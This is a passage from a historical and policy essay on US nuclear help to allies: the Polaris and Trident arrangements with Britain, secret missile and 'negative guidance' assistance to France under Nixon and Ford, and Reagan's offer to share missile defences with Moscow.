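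Kennedy then cancelled the American order for Skybolt and met Macmillan at Nassau from 18 to 21 December 1962, the same week that McNaughton spoke about weapon locks in Ann Arbor. According to the communiqué, published by The American Presidency Project as *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan*, Kennedy explained that Skybolt would be late and over budget, and that the United States had other weapons. He offered to continue developing it if Britain paid half the remaining cost. Macmillan declined, turned down another air-launched missile called Hound Dog, and asked for Polaris.

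Kennedy agreed to supply Polaris missiles without warheads "on a continuing basis". Britain would build the submarines and the warheads, and would assign the force to NATO, where both governments hoped to create a multilateral nuclear force. Macmillan kept an exception that let Britain use the submarines for its own purposes where its government "may decide that supreme national interests are at stake".

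The Spectator (1962) predicted that this arrangement would break down over who judged what counted as a supreme national interest. If Washington did, Britain had given up its independent deterrent, but if London did, assigning the submarines to NATO did little to dismantle national forces. The communiqué gives that decision to the British government, so Britain kept a national force. The multilateral force never came into being.

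Time's *Beyond Skybolt* doubted that Britain could afford any independent long-range missile force and pointed out that the country had no submarine able to fire Polaris. Britain built four such submarines, on time and within budget according to Wikipedia's *Polaris Sales Agreement*. Time underestimated how much cheaper such a force is when another country has already developed the missile.

### What Britain builds and what it buys

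The UK Government's *Polaris Sales Agreement* (1963), which the two countries signed on 6 April 1963, sets out what each will supply. The United States sells the missiles with their guidance, the launching and handling gear, the fire control system that prepares the missiles for firing, and the ship's navigation system. It also sells spare parts, training, the use of American test ranges, and the technical documentation Britain needs to maintain and repair the equipment. Britain provides the submarines and the warheads. The agreement excludes information about American submarine reactors, which the 1958 agreement covered.

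To coordinate the work between the two navies, each government appointed a project officer and placed liaison staff in the other's office. A joint steering group met about every three months, alternating between the two countries. If either side modified the missile system, it had to offer the modification to the other.

Several clauses would reassure a recipient worried about a backdoor. American factories build the British missiles in the same production programme as American ones, to the same documents and quality standards, so it would be hard to sabotage the British missiles without sabotaging the American ones too. A British officer may also watch the inspections.

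Trident made the arrangement closer. In 1980 Margaret Thatcher and Jimmy Carter agreed on the sale of the first version, Trident C4. When the Reagan administration brought forward the larger D5, Britain switched to it in 1982 to avoid being left with a missile that the American navy was about to abandon. Britain had already had this problem with Polaris, which the Americans retired while Britain still depended on it, and had to pay for new rocket motors that no other customer needed.

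Britain had serviced its Polaris missiles in Scotland, but to save money it chose to have its Trident missiles serviced at the American base at Kings Bay, Georgia. It bought title to 58 missiles but does not own any particular ones. A British submarine collects missiles from the shared stock at Kings Bay, sails to Coulport in Scotland to have British warheads fitted, and later returns the missiles to Georgia for maintenance, after which they may go to sea in American submarines.

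The shared stock makes a backdoor in the missile itself even less likely, because nobody knows for certain which missiles Britain will draw. It does not protect against backdoors in the equipment and software that only British submarines use. It also lets the Americans see how many missiles each submarine loads, and when. Britain can accept this, but a state that feared an American first strike would be revealing some of the information it most needed to hide.

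Even the British half of the system contains American parts. The British warhead sits inside an American-made re-entry body, the shell that protects it on the way down, and Britain buys some other non-nuclear components for it from the United States. The first British nuclear submarine, launched in 1960, ran on the American reactor sold under Article III. British engineers then used what they had learned from it to design their own.

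### From runways to the sea

The first British Polaris submarine went on patrol in 1968, and in 1969 the navy took over from the bombers as the main deterrent. An attacker who wanted to destroy the bombers needed a list of airfields and enough missiles to hit them within a few minutes. To destroy a patrolling submarine, the attacker would have to find it in a large area of ocean and strike before it fired, and could not be sure of having succeeded. Britain has kept at least one missile submarine at sea without a break since 1969.

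It takes about four submarines to keep one on patrol, because at any time one is usually in a long refit and the others are training, under repair or preparing to sail. Submarines in port are easy targets, so in a surprise attack the whole deterrent may depend on one boat. If an attacker has a 5% chance of finding and sinking a patrolling submarine before it can fire, the chance of losing the whole deterrent is 5% with one boat at sea and 0.25% with two, provided that finding one does not help to find the other. A fifth Polaris submarine would have let Britain keep two at sea much of the time, but the government cancelled it in 1965.

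As with the fifty launchers, a breakthrough in detection would probably expose both boats at once. Britain no longer has bombers or land-based missiles to fall back on, so its deterrent depends on submarines remaining hard to find.

Continuous patrols have an advantage that this arithmetic leaves out, which is that no submarine has to leave port in a crisis. In *The Future of the UK's Strategic Nuclear Deterrent* (2006), the UK Government's reply to Parliament's Defence Committee, the Ministry of Defence argued that such a departure could make the crisis worse. An enemy might see the submarine sail and expect an attack, or might strike before it got away. Ministers don't need to hurry if a submarine is already hidden at sea.

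Not everyone thinks this is worth the cost. According to Ritchie's *Beyond Trident*, Des Browne, defence secretary from 2006 to 2008, later argued that Britain could end continuous patrols and save money. If a surprise attack is very unlikely, a navy that can get a submarine to sea within weeks may be enough. But the warning would have to come early, and ministers would have to believe it.

Even if a submarine stays hidden, its missiles may fail. British test launches failed in 2016 and 2024. Britain test-fires a missile only once every few years, too rarely to learn much about reliability from its own results, so its confidence in Trident rests mainly on the long and very good American record with the same missile.

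The patrols are also harder to keep up than they were. Watkins and Panda (2026), in *Britain's Nuclear Question*, discussed the strain that an ageing fleet puts on them. Some patrols now last more than six months because the next submarine is not ready. A submarine leaving port also needs other ships to check that nobody is following it. In the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Defence in the High North* (2026), members of Parliament complained of a shortage of anti-submarine frigates and poor submarine availability. The American supply of missiles cannot make up for submarines that Britain has not repaired.

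### The price

Under the Polaris agreement Britain paid the same contract prices as the American navy, plus a share of overheads and the cost of transport. It added 5% to the contract price of missiles and equipment as its contribution to research and development after 1 January 1963. It also paid the full cost of any work done only for British needs. Every quarter Britain paid enough dollars into a trust fund to cover the next three months' bills, so the United States never had to lend it money.

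Washington could also waive the 5% charge in exchange for British concessions. In the mid-1960s it wanted a military base on Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, and Britain separated the Chagos Islands from its colony of Mauritius to make way for it. In return, the United States secretly waived up to $14 million of Britain's Polaris contribution, equal to the 5% charge on $280 million of missiles and equipment.

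The 1982 terms for Trident replaced the percentage with a fixed contribution of about $116 million towards the missile's development, which cost the United States several billion dollars. Britain also agreed to man air defences at American bases on its territory. The British government put the cost of its whole Trident programme, including the submarines and warheads, at about £7.5 billion in 1981 prices. Paul estimated in *Keir Starmer must decouple nuclear deterrent from US, says Ed Davey* that Trident takes up about 6% of the annual defence budget.

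Developing a British missile would cost far more than relying on American ones. LabourList's *Britain needs a truly independent nuclear deterrent* (2026) estimates tens of billions of pounds to develop one and billions more each year to sustain it. The article favours a British missile, so the estimate probably isn't inflated to discourage people.

### Who can fire, and for how long

In 2006, the Defence Committee distinguished two kinds of independence. A country with independence of operation can fire its weapons without anybody's permission, and one with independence of acquisition can also build and replace them without anybody's help. France had paid much more to have both, while Britain had settled for independence of operation.

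The Ministry of Defence replied that Trident was "fully operationally independent". Only the prime minister can authorise its use, even as part of a NATO response. British equipment transmits the order in British codes, and the missile uses inertial guidance rather than the American GPS satellites. According to published accounts, British submarines have no locks that require a code from outside the boat, so neither London nor Washington can stop a crew from firing by withholding one. Sceptics cannot test these claims, but the claims are consistent with what is public about the system, and nobody has produced good evidence of an American veto.

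The committee had also asked the ministry to clarify how the system depended technically on the United States. The ministry disagreed with much of the evidence the committee had heard on independence, but its answer was about firing the missiles. It did not explain what would happen to them if Kings Bay stopped admitting British submarines.

The best-known estimate of how long the British force would last without American help came from the Trident Commission, organised by BASIC, a research group in London that works for disarmament. BASIC's *The Trident Commission* lists its eight members, who included Browne and the former Conservative defence secretary Malcolm Rifkind as co-chairs, a former chief of the defence staff and a former ambassador to the United Nations. Although several members were unlikely opponents of Trident, their report of July 2014 judged that the force would probably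 last "months rather than years" if the United States withdrew its cooperation completely, according to press wording preserved by News Sniffer. BASIC's *UK’s nuclear deterrent entirely dependent on the US* repeats a Guardian article's summary, "months at best", which omits the commission's "probably".

This estimate may be too short. A submarine at sea on the day of a break would still have its orders, warheads and missiles, and the missiles would not fail at once. How long the rest of the force lasted would depend on stocks of spare parts and on how much maintenance British engineers could improvise, and the public knows little about either. But even a generous estimate leaves a long gap. If Britain needed 15 years to develop a new ballistic missile, a hypothetical but reasonable figure, it would have no reliable deterrent for 14 years if the force lasted one year without American help,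 and for 10 years if it lasted five. A recipient can shorten the gap more cheaply by storing parts and learning to service the equipment than by developing its own missile.

The commission still recommended keeping the deterrent. According to the BBC's *Keeping Trident nuclear weapons 'in UK's national interest'*, its members thought Trident met their tests of credibility, scale, survivability, reach and readiness. One of their reasons for keeping it was that Britain could not expect the United States to protect Europe for ever. The Conversation's *Trident report just the start of the debate on UK nuclear future* quotes that argument alongside the commission's conclusion that the American relationship is critical to maintaining the British programme. These points are hard to reconcile, because a force that needs American maintenance is good insurance against an American president who hesitates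 to risk war for Europe but much worse insurance against one who breaks with Britain altogether.

Some critics think the dependence matters even if the supply never stops. In *The Future of Britain's WMD*, Admiral Raymond Lygo, who had directed the modernisation of the navy's strategic systems, expected the nuclear relationship to keep tying Britain to American policy. However, Harold Wilson refused to send troops to Vietnam while Britain was taking delivery of Polaris missiles, and the United States kept supplying them. But when a government avoids a quarrel because it fears losing its missiles, the public sees no dispute, so cases like Wilson's probably make American influence look weaker than it is.

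### No end date

The 1958 agreement already had no overall expiry date, although either side could end the exchange of information with a year's notice at set intervals. The two governments had to renew the later provisions for transferring materials and components about every ten years, and each renewal went before Congress. The Acronym Institute (2004) published George W. Bush's message submitting one renewal under the Atomic Energy Act.

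The July 2024 amendment removed the agreement's remaining expiry date, which would have fallen that December. IPFM, a group of independent experts on nuclear materials, compiled the amended text in *US-UK Mutual Defense Agreement (2024)* (2024). Britain no longer has to worry that a hostile Congress will let the arrangement lapse. But the agreement still doesn't guarantee supply, because each government judges for itself whether a particular transfer serves its own security. An American administration could therefore leave it in force and send very little. The Polaris agreement is firmer because it commits the United States to provide missiles in the quantities that Britain requires.

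The next generation of submarines will continue the arrangement into the second half of the century. Britain's Dreadnought class and America's Columbia class share a common missile compartment, the section of the hull that holds the launch tubes. Shipyards assemble the tubes in groups of four, with three groups in each British boat and four in each American one. A British factory makes some of the tubes for both navies, so the United States now also depends on Britain to a small degree.

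Britain is also designing a replacement warhead, Astraea, alongside the American W93. Astraea will be British but will use the same new American re-entry body. In 2020, when some members of Congress wanted to cut money for the W93, the British defence secretary wrote urging them to fund it, because the British programme depended on the American one. Much like Macmillan with Skybolt, he had to wait to see whether Washington would finish a weapon that Britain needed.

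### Doubts about Washington

On 19 January 2026, while Donald Trump was threatening to annex Greenland, Prime Minister Keir Starmer told reporters that the deterrent "requires us to have a good relationship with the United States". The LabourList article treats this as an admission that nuclear dependence limits British foreign policy, including over the American war with Iran. Yet Britain stayed out of that war at first, and although Trump was openly angry about it, as Paul described, he did not cut off Trident support.

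In March 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy nevertheless advised the government to plan for a worst case in which Europe could not count on American support, as The National reported in *Britain ‘should prepare to no longer rely on US in a crisis’* (2026). Padgett's *UK and NATO allies must prepare for crisis without US support* quotes the committee's warning that tension between the British and American governments could make the supply arrangements less reliable "in the near future". In *MPs and Lords call for more clarity on Government’s plan*, the committee still called an independent deterrent "integral" to national security and asked ministers to explain how they would extend nuclear cooperation with France.

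The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, went further. In *Britain’s nuclear deterrent depends on Trump. It’s time to change that*, his party proposes that Britain first learn to maintain its Trident missiles at home and then build its own missile for the 2040s. It wrongly calls the present missiles "leased". Britain owns a share of a stock in Georgia, although in a crisis that may not feel very different from leasing. Maintenance at home is the better half of the plan, because the force could last longer without American help and Britain serviced Polaris itself for decades. This work would still need American parts and documents at first.

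Working with France might reduce the cost of a new missile, and LabourList's contributor thinks it need not replace one dependence with another. Chatham House, a London research institute, was more doubtful in the assessment Paul reported, since Britain would then rely on France. There is also a legal obstacle, because both the 1958 and 1963 agreements require Britain to get American consent before it passes American nuclear information or missile technology to a third country. British engineers have worked with American designs for more than sixty years, so they would have trouble proving that what they told the French did not come from those designs.

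Other proposals would keep Trident and add to it. Bowen (2026), in *The UK’s return to ‘the sub-strategic nuclear game’*, argued for a second, sovereign nuclear system. Such a system could survive a breakthrough in anti-submarine warfare, if Britain could afford it and based it somewhere safer than the old bomber airfields. Kwong (2026), in *Don't abandon the US-UK nuclear relationship*, urged Washington not to underestimate what it gets from its nuclear relationship with Britain.

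### An ally's terms

Britain accepted this dependence because it did not expect the United States to attack it. Its missiles had to survive a Soviet strike, and the Americans could know how many there were and service them at Kings Bay, Georgia, without making them more vulnerable to one. Russia or China would want protection partly against the United States itself, so neither could sensibly send its submarines there.

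American law would also be an obstacle. The Atomic Energy Act allows this kind of nuclear sharing only with a country that contributes to a common defence with the United States, and Congress can review the agreement. Some advice on hardening a silo or quieting a submarine may contain no nuclear weapon information, so a donor could give it without using the Act's exception for allies, although export controls would still apply. The British exception rested on a wartime partnership and a military alliance, and the two navies then spent decades working in each other's offices. France was also an ally and tested its own bomb in 1960, but it did not get the same terms.

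## 1958 to 1996: secret American help for the French nuclear force

France got American help later than Britain did, in secret and on a much smaller scale. After its first nuclear test, it began building its own missiles and submarines despite Washington's disapproval. In the early 1970s, American engineers started advising the French on how to make those weapons work and survive. The help was almost entirely information, so the French case is a better guide than the British one to what a donor could offer a state that refuses to depend on it.

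### A decade of refusal

The fullest account of secret American help for the French nuclear force is the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, in which William Burr of the National Security Archive introduces more than fifty declassified documents. Eisenhower was willing to share nuclear weapon technology with France, but the Atomic Energy Act was an obstacle, and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, preferred to delay. In 1959 Washington did agree to sell France enriched uranium for a land-based prototype of a submarine reactor, but not a working reactor like Britain's. Kennedy wrote to Macmillan in 1961 that if America helped the French, the Germans would be significantly more likely to want nuclear weapons of their own (Burr 2011, *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help*).

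After Nassau, Kennedy offered Charles de Gaulle Polaris missiles on terms similar to those he had given Macmillan. France had no submarine that could carry them and no warhead that would fit, and de Gaulle would not assign his force to NATO. He refused publicly in January 1963. That August, American officials were still discussing a further offer.

In April 1964 the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) made refusal the formal policy. The United States would oppose new national nuclear forces unless their owners assigned them to NATO, with the same exception for supreme national interests that Macmillan had won. So the United States objected at least as much to French control of the weapons as to France having them. Rusk explained in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk* that officials should deny France anything that would significantly help its independent strategic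 force or make the United States look like a major supplier, but should take equal care not to deny it anything else. This line was already hard to draw, because in the same year the United States began delivering the tanker aircraft that French bombers needed to reach Soviet targets.

### "Minimal aid"

Richard Nixon admired de Gaulle and wanted better relations with France. In December 1969 the French armaments ministry asked the Pentagon for help making its ballistic missiles more reliable, improving the re-entry vehicles around their warheads, and learning to guide missiles by the stars. Two months later President Georges Pompidou visited Washington and acknowledged to Nixon that French missiles might not reach their targets. Nixon decided to be "forthcoming" in response to the French request.

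American officials then argued for a year about what that meant. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, an aide to Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, complained that a long study of the options had left the purpose of the help unclear. It could be to raise the French to the British level, lower the British to the French level, or settle both somewhere in between, and nobody seems to have decided which. In March 1971 Nixon approved "minimal aid", under which Americans would help France improve its existing missiles but not develop new ones. Kissinger presented it to him as a political gesture to Paris that would not greatly change nuclear policy towards other countries.

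The two sides agreed that June that French engineers would send summaries of their technical problems, the Americans would reply with advice, and the engineers would then meet. John Foster, who had run the Pentagon's research, described the results at a meeting recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* of 31 August 1973. He said the Americans had helped the French bond solid fuel to the missile casing, deal with corrosion in high-pressure tanks, and reduce the danger of an accidental launch inside a submarine. They had also helped with drifting gyroscopes, which force a submarine to surface and take its position from the stars, leaving it very vulnerable. Foster said the gyroscope problem could be crucial to the survival of the force, and he believed they had solved it. This help with the gyroscopes is the clearest example of survivability assistance in the French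 record, and it seems to have required only advice.

Talks on weapon safety started later, in June 1972, because the administration first had to win over Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. American officials could explain the principles of PALs but not the details. They found that the French were already cautious about safety. They also learned about the French arsenal, which was one reason they had agreed to talk. They kept the British informed, although they had promised the French not to tell third parties. By early 1974, Walsh thought the United States had little left to gain from the exchanges and was satisfied that French safety practices were adequate (*Memorandum From the Deputy Director of the Office of Strategic and Space*). The French believed they had benefited and wanted to go further, for example by discussing how to keep the two countries' missile submarines out of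 each other's way.

Nixon had meanwhile loosened the limits a little. In March 1973, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* allowed the Pentagon to share with France general methods of hardening missiles, re-entry vehicles and silos against nuclear effects. The Pentagon could also sell France small machines that simulate those effects, and pass on information about Soviet missile defences.

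### "That's the wrong way"

The French wanted more than this. On 1 June 1973, at a meeting in Iceland, Nixon offered Pompidou help with the French nuclear programme and said the offer had no "political price", according to the Office of the Historian's *France, 1973–1976*. The French defence minister, Robert Galley, then made two secret visits to the United States. The meeting on the second visit, on 31 August, was held on the patio of Kissinger's office in California. If reporters found out, Kissinger would say that Galley had stopped on his way back from Tahiti.

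When Galley returned in September, openly this time, he listed what France needed in order of priority. His first priority was advice on which of three approaches to take in designing the first stage of a warhead. He asked for what both governments called negative guidance, rather than for an American design. *Memorandum From the President’s Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)* (Scowcroft, 1973) forwarded the record of the meeting to Kissinger.

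Kissinger told Galley that the procedure would work like a seminar. The French would work out several designs and present them to a few American experts. The Americans would say that one was wrong and another too complicated, but they would not hand over a design of their own. Only two or three French officials would take part. Back in France, they would tell their engineers that the choice came from France's own tests. Galley promised that there would be no written trace of the help and offered to show the Americans all of France's atomic data.

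Two short answers are enough to eliminate two designs out of three, which could spare the French a series of tests and several years of work on each wrong choice. Burr compares the procedure to the game of twenty questions, in which twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from more than a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). An adviser who answers every question will eventually give away the design even if he never volunteers anything, so the number of questions matters more than the form of the answers.

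The recipient also has to think of the candidates. Galley said that France would not ask how to design a warhead if it had never designed one. Negative guidance saves a competent nuclear state from false starts but is nearly useless to a beginner, so it is a relatively safe way to help states that already have the bomb. The method also applies beyond warheads. An adviser could tell a foreign navy that one of its plans for quieting a submarine would fail, without revealing how his own navy does it.

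### The law, and what remains unproven

The Atomic Energy Act controls the communication of Restricted Data, a legal category that includes the design of nuclear weapons. Kissinger and Foster reasoned that commenting on a French design, known as negative guidance, did not transfer American data, so they did not need to ask Congress. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, told Galley that negative guidance was probably lawful but delicate. His department did not want to begin without a formal presidential determination, which would have required the president to certify that France was contributing substantially to mutual defence. This was awkward because France had left NATO's military command. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was less of an obstacle because France is a nuclear-weapon state under its terms.

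Kissinger's legal theory was weak, because if a design's failure is secret, telling someone "that design is wrong" reveals the secret. His own staff saw this problem in a related case. The Pentagon was holding samples of French re-entry vehicle material that it hoped to expose to an American underground nuclear test in Nevada, although President Gerald Ford had ruled out such exposures in June 1975. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt recommended including the samples in a useful test that October without telling the French. But they warned that it would be extremely difficult to keep the result from the French, who needed only a simple confirmation that the material was acceptable. Kissinger approved the plan.

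The ban did not last long. In May 1976, *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Rumsfeld to President Ford* listed the testing of re-entry vehicle material among the programmes already under way. Rumsfeld wanted to put off discussing it with the French president, but Ford decided to go ahead.

Whether Americans ever gave negative guidance on warheads is less certain. Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton, interviewed more than a hundred former officials for a 1989 article in *Foreign Policy* and concluded that they had. The declassified documents confirm that the French kept asking for it, but contain no record that the Americans had provided it by the end of 1975. The French requested a meeting for 10 October 1973 solely to discuss it, but the Americans postponed the meeting. In March 1974 Walsh wrote that nobody had acted on any of the new forms of help that Schlesinger had discussed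 with Galley. In 1975 the French armaments chief believed that the White House had approved negative guidance, but Sonnenfeldt told one of his aides that it had only promised to look at the problem.

Ullman's sources thought that cooperation was most intense later, under Jimmy Carter, but few papers from those years are public. The sources also admitted that nobody knew what American scientists told their French colleagues over lunch and dinner. In WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation*, the French analyst Bruno Tertrais added that Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, Pompidou's successor, mentioned the technique in his memoirs. Officials from both countries therefore describe the same practice, and it probably took place at some point after 1975. We don't know what the Americans ruled out or how much it helped.

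### Accuracy as the dividing line

The United States tried from the start to help France retaliate without helping it attack Soviet missiles. In 1970 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, was willing to help with reliability and re-entry materials but resisted sharing star trackers, which let a missile correct its course by sighting a star. He thought that they could make French missiles accurate enough for counterforce strikes, and that other countries might react badly if they found out about the help. Foster told the French that the Americans could not help with star trackers but could explore inertial guidance for submarine missiles with them.

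There is good reason to withhold help with improving accuracy, because a force meant only to retaliate against cities can do without it. A large bomb that lands a kilometre off target still destroys much of a city, but it may leave a missile silo intact. Against a silo, halving the typical miss distance does roughly as much as making the explosion eight times larger.

*Memorandum From President Ford to Secretary of Defense Schlesinger*, dated 23 June 1975, set more detailed limits on American help and extended it to France's new generation of missiles, which the 1971 decision had excluded. The purpose was to make the French force more reliable and "decrease the nuclear vulnerability" of its missiles. Americans could now help France assess how a Soviet attack might damage its missile forces, and could discuss quieter submarines, submarine tactics and harder silos. They could also help with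 multiple re-entry vehicles (MRVs), which scatter several warheads around one target so that defences have more to shoot at. They could not help with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile attack several separate targets, including silos if it is accurate enough.

Galley had already found a problem with this distinction. In California, Kissinger argued that a deterrent force might need MRVs but not MIRVs, unless its targets were silos. Galley answered that MRVs arrive along similar paths, which helps the defender prepare, whereas MIRVs arrive along different ones. MIRVs could therefore make even a purely retaliatory force harder to stop, although Washington classed them as counterforce technology. Kissinger called Galley's point interesting and wanted the two sides to analyse it numerically. Galley's colleague Jean Blancard added that with more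 than three MRVs, some might fall outside a large city.

The permitted help could also serve offensive purposes. Better gyroscopes help a submarine stay hidden, but they also allow it to fix its position more precisely, which makes its missiles more accurate. Ford listed guidance among the subjects that Americans could discuss. More reliable missiles are better for any purpose, including a first strike. A mechanism for releasing several warheads at one target is a step towards one that can aim them at separate targets.

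Although some of the help crossed the line, it did little harm in this case because the French force was so small. Kissinger told Galley that he saw no possibility of France achieving a counterforce capability, and Galley agreed that the French force was a deterrent. Even after France put six-warhead missiles to sea in 1985, it had only a few hundred warheads against well over a thousand Soviet silos. The same advice would be riskier if the recipient's rival had only a few dozen missiles. In that case, a donor would do better to help only with silos and submarine hulls, because such help does not improve missile accuracy.

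Even on submarines, Ford allowed only limited exchanges. Americans were not allowed to give specifics on how well their forces could hunt submarines or destroy hardened targets, or to reveal the weak points of their missile forces. These limits mattered relatively little to France, which was worried about the Soviet navy. A country that feared the American navy would not get the information it most wanted.

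### Warning that France could not build

France's land-based missiles were the weakest part of its force. Kissinger told Galley that 38 Soviet SS-11 missiles had a 95% chance of destroying them unless France had warning of an incoming attack. France then had 18 missiles in silos on the Plateau d'Albion, in the south-east, so the Soviets would have fired about two missiles at each silo, from a stock of roughly a thousand.

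The 95% figure is ambiguous. If it was the chance of destroying each silo, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all 18 was 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%. Moscow would then have faced about a 60% chance that at least one missile survived, so the silos still contributed something to deterrence. If 95% was the chance of destroying all 18, each silo had only about a 0.3% chance of surviving, which is hard to believe given how inaccurate the SS-11 was.

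Galley said everything was within France's grasp except early warning. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* of 17 August 1973 records that Foster had discussed this with Kissinger and Schlesinger two weeks before the meeting in California. He thought that if the French tried to build their own radar, the expense would make them give up. The alternative was to give them the readout from American warning satellites, perhaps as part of an arrangement for all of NATO. Kissinger would not agree to supply the data, and wanted only to tell Galley that something of the kind might be available.

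Warning could have saved the missiles in silos only if France fired them before the attack landed. Foster had suggested earlier in 1973 that American data could give France that option. A French president would then have had minutes to decide whether to destroy Soviet cities based on data he could not check. If he fired on a false alarm, Moscow might well have blamed Washington too. American warning computers produced serious false alarms in 1979 and 1980.

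In September 1973 the two governments tentatively agreed to cooperate on six subjects, including warning, but Walsh's memo shows that cooperation on warning had produced nothing by March 1974. Ford's 1975 directive let officials discuss how the Soviets might attack French missiles and their communications, but did not mention giving France warning data.

### Keeping the French waiting

At the August meeting with Schlesinger and Foster, Kissinger called the French programme "a totally cynical exercise". He was quarrelling with the European Community, feared it was becoming a bloc against the United States, and hoped to use France to break its unity. The French would hope to get ahead of the British, but he meant only to keep the two countries even, and for now he would give the French "tidbits". The Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation, 'French Nuclear Discussion'* (1973) records that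 a few days earlier he wanted to make Galley "drool" without giving anything up.

He also had less cynical reasons to help. He said that if the French were going to have a deterrent, it should be a good one, and he wanted them "over the hump" by 1976 because he feared that a failed programme might bring a neutralist government to power in Paris. Both aims required some real help. But a donor who wants influence has to leave the recipient wanting more, which conflicts with the needs of a recipient that faces a serious threat and must have the problem fixed.

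The Middle East war of October 1973 soon tested the arrangement. France and other European countries opposed American policy, and Kissinger told the French ambassador that the Europeans had behaved "as hostile powers". An American general warned Galley that French policies were removing the political basis for the earlier understandings. France then resisted Kissinger at an energy conference in Washington in February 1974. Walsh said the Pentagon could either suspend the whole programme or freeze the new projects and threaten the rest. He preferred the threat, because he expected French engineers with something valuable to lose to press their politicians to cooperate. The Pentagon planned to delay the new projects and slow the existing ones. Pompidou felt misled, because the offer he had accepted nine months earlier had no political conditions.

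Giscard's election in May 1974 improved relations but did not speed up the talks. Before Ford met him on Martinique that December, Sonnenfeldt and Lord, in *Briefing Memorandum From the Counselor (Sonnenfeldt)*, advised using missile help as an incentive and providing it gradually, without committing to a general programme. Kissinger told Schlesinger in February 1975 that they had to "dribble this out" to keep control and leverage. In August Giscard complained to Ford that the talks were very slow, and asked for negative guidance on submarines and MIRVs.

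Kissinger's method of giving help slowly makes sense when the help is information. Britain has to keep returning its missiles to Georgia for servicing, which the United States could threaten to stop. But once it had told French engineers how to bond fuel to a casing, it could not take that knowledge back, so it had leverage only over what it hadn't yet shared. Even that leverage was limited, because the French could also work things out for themselves. The most Washington could threaten to withhold was the saving from timely help, which Rumsfeld, who had replaced Schlesinger as defence secretary, estimated in 1976 at up to three to five years and considerable expense.

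The leverage probably did not achieve much. *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of Defense for International Security Affairs (McAuliffe)*, written late in 1976, lists what France may have done in return. France had settled an American claim over the bases it had closed, offering $100 million. It had also prepared plans for its forces to fight alongside NATO in a war and for American supplies to cross its territory. These steps were useful, but McAuliffe did not know whether the programme had caused any of them. As far as he knew, the two countries had done no joint planning for strategic nuclear war, which he considered one of the most logical things to ask for in return.

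### Germany and the talks with Moscow

Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the American side in the strategic arms talks with Moscow, opposed helping the French missile programme. In June 1970, after sharing a flight home with Foster, he wrote to Kissinger about the idea and said "please don't". He thought American help could damage the arms talks and hurt relations with Germany.

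The German danger, as Kennedy had described it to Macmillan, was that if America helped France, West Germans might ask why they alone should go without nuclear weapons. The French did not want a German bomb either, and in 1972 Defence Minister Michel Debré told Kissinger that West Germany should receive no nuclear aid. West Germany ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and never built a bomb. The programme's secrecy weakens this as evidence against Smith, because the West German public had nothing to react to.

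His concern about Moscow was reasonable, since the Soviet Union did count allied forces against the United States. When the two countries signed their first strategic arms agreement in 1972, Moscow declared that it would be entitled to more missile submarines if America's allies built more. But quieting a French submarine does not change the number of submarines, so that kind of help disturbs an agreement based on counting much less than new missiles or extra warheads would. Sonnenfeldt told Kissinger that a French force that complicated Soviet planning was not necessarily compatible with talks meant to stabilize the Soviet-American relationship, although he thought it would be some time before that force was very threatening.

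Rumsfeld raised another objection in 1976. He was uneasy about helping a country that might start a nuclear conflict on its own, because France seemed to rely on a "trip-wire" strategy, under which it might use nuclear weapons early in a war. Better protection for those weapons would have given a French president less reason to launch them hastily, but it would also have made his threat to use them first more believable.

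### Disclosure and the later agreements

Kissinger had told Galley that they must assume their cooperation would become known sooner or later, and that they had to be able to survive its disclosure. Ullman's article made it public in May 1989. He wrote that the covert programme had "almost certainly" broken American law, although he thought it had strengthened the Western deterrent.

Washington confirmed the cooperation at once and denied that it was illegal. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*, the administration called the cooperation confidential but not covert and traced its legal basis to a 1961 agreement to exchange classified information about training, planning, protection against nuclear effects, and the operation of delivery systems. The two countries had suspended that agreement in 1966 and resumed it in 1972. A Pentagon spokesman said that the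 United States had helped improve the "operational effectiveness and survivability" of French strategic missiles and their command systems.

Much of the missile help fits the subjects covered by the 1961 agreement, but advice on warhead design does not obviously fit them, so Washington's reply did not resolve the question of negative guidance. The official dates were also slightly wrong, because American and French engineers were already discussing missiles under Nixon's instructions by June 1971.

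The French defence ministry also confirmed the help but insisted that its forces did not depend on "foreign technologies", the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989) reported. This claim was fair, because when Washington froze the new projects in 1974, France lost time but its submarines could keep sailing with French missiles and warheads. Tertrais judged that France remained more independent than Britain technically, industrially and operationally. He also wrote that, as far as is publicly known, the Americans never gave France a warhead design that it could not have developed itself.

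In 1985, before Ullman's article appeared, France and the United States amended their 1961 agreement to allow exchanges of certain classified information about the safety, security and reliability of nuclear activities and installations. Tertrais said this brought the nuclear side of the relationship into line with American law, which suggests he did not think all of it had complied before. That side also became more of an exchange, although missile help seems to have remained one-way. Bill Clinton and Jacques Chirac renewed the cooperation in 1996, as both countries were giving up nuclear tests. Each country would now have to judge the condition of its warheads without exploding any, which gave it a reason to share information with the other.

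## 1983 to 2007: offers of defences, warning data and warhead security to Moscow

The United States made its most generous offer to the Soviet Union, which, unlike France, had to worry about an American attack. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced research into shooting down ballistic missiles in flight, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Within a week he suggested that a future president might give the technology to Moscow to prove that nobody had reason to fear it. He repeated the offer to Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva in November 1985. According to the Nuclear Museum, Gorbachev thought an effective defence would give the United States a first-strike advantage, and he did not find the offer credible.

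### "Milking machines"

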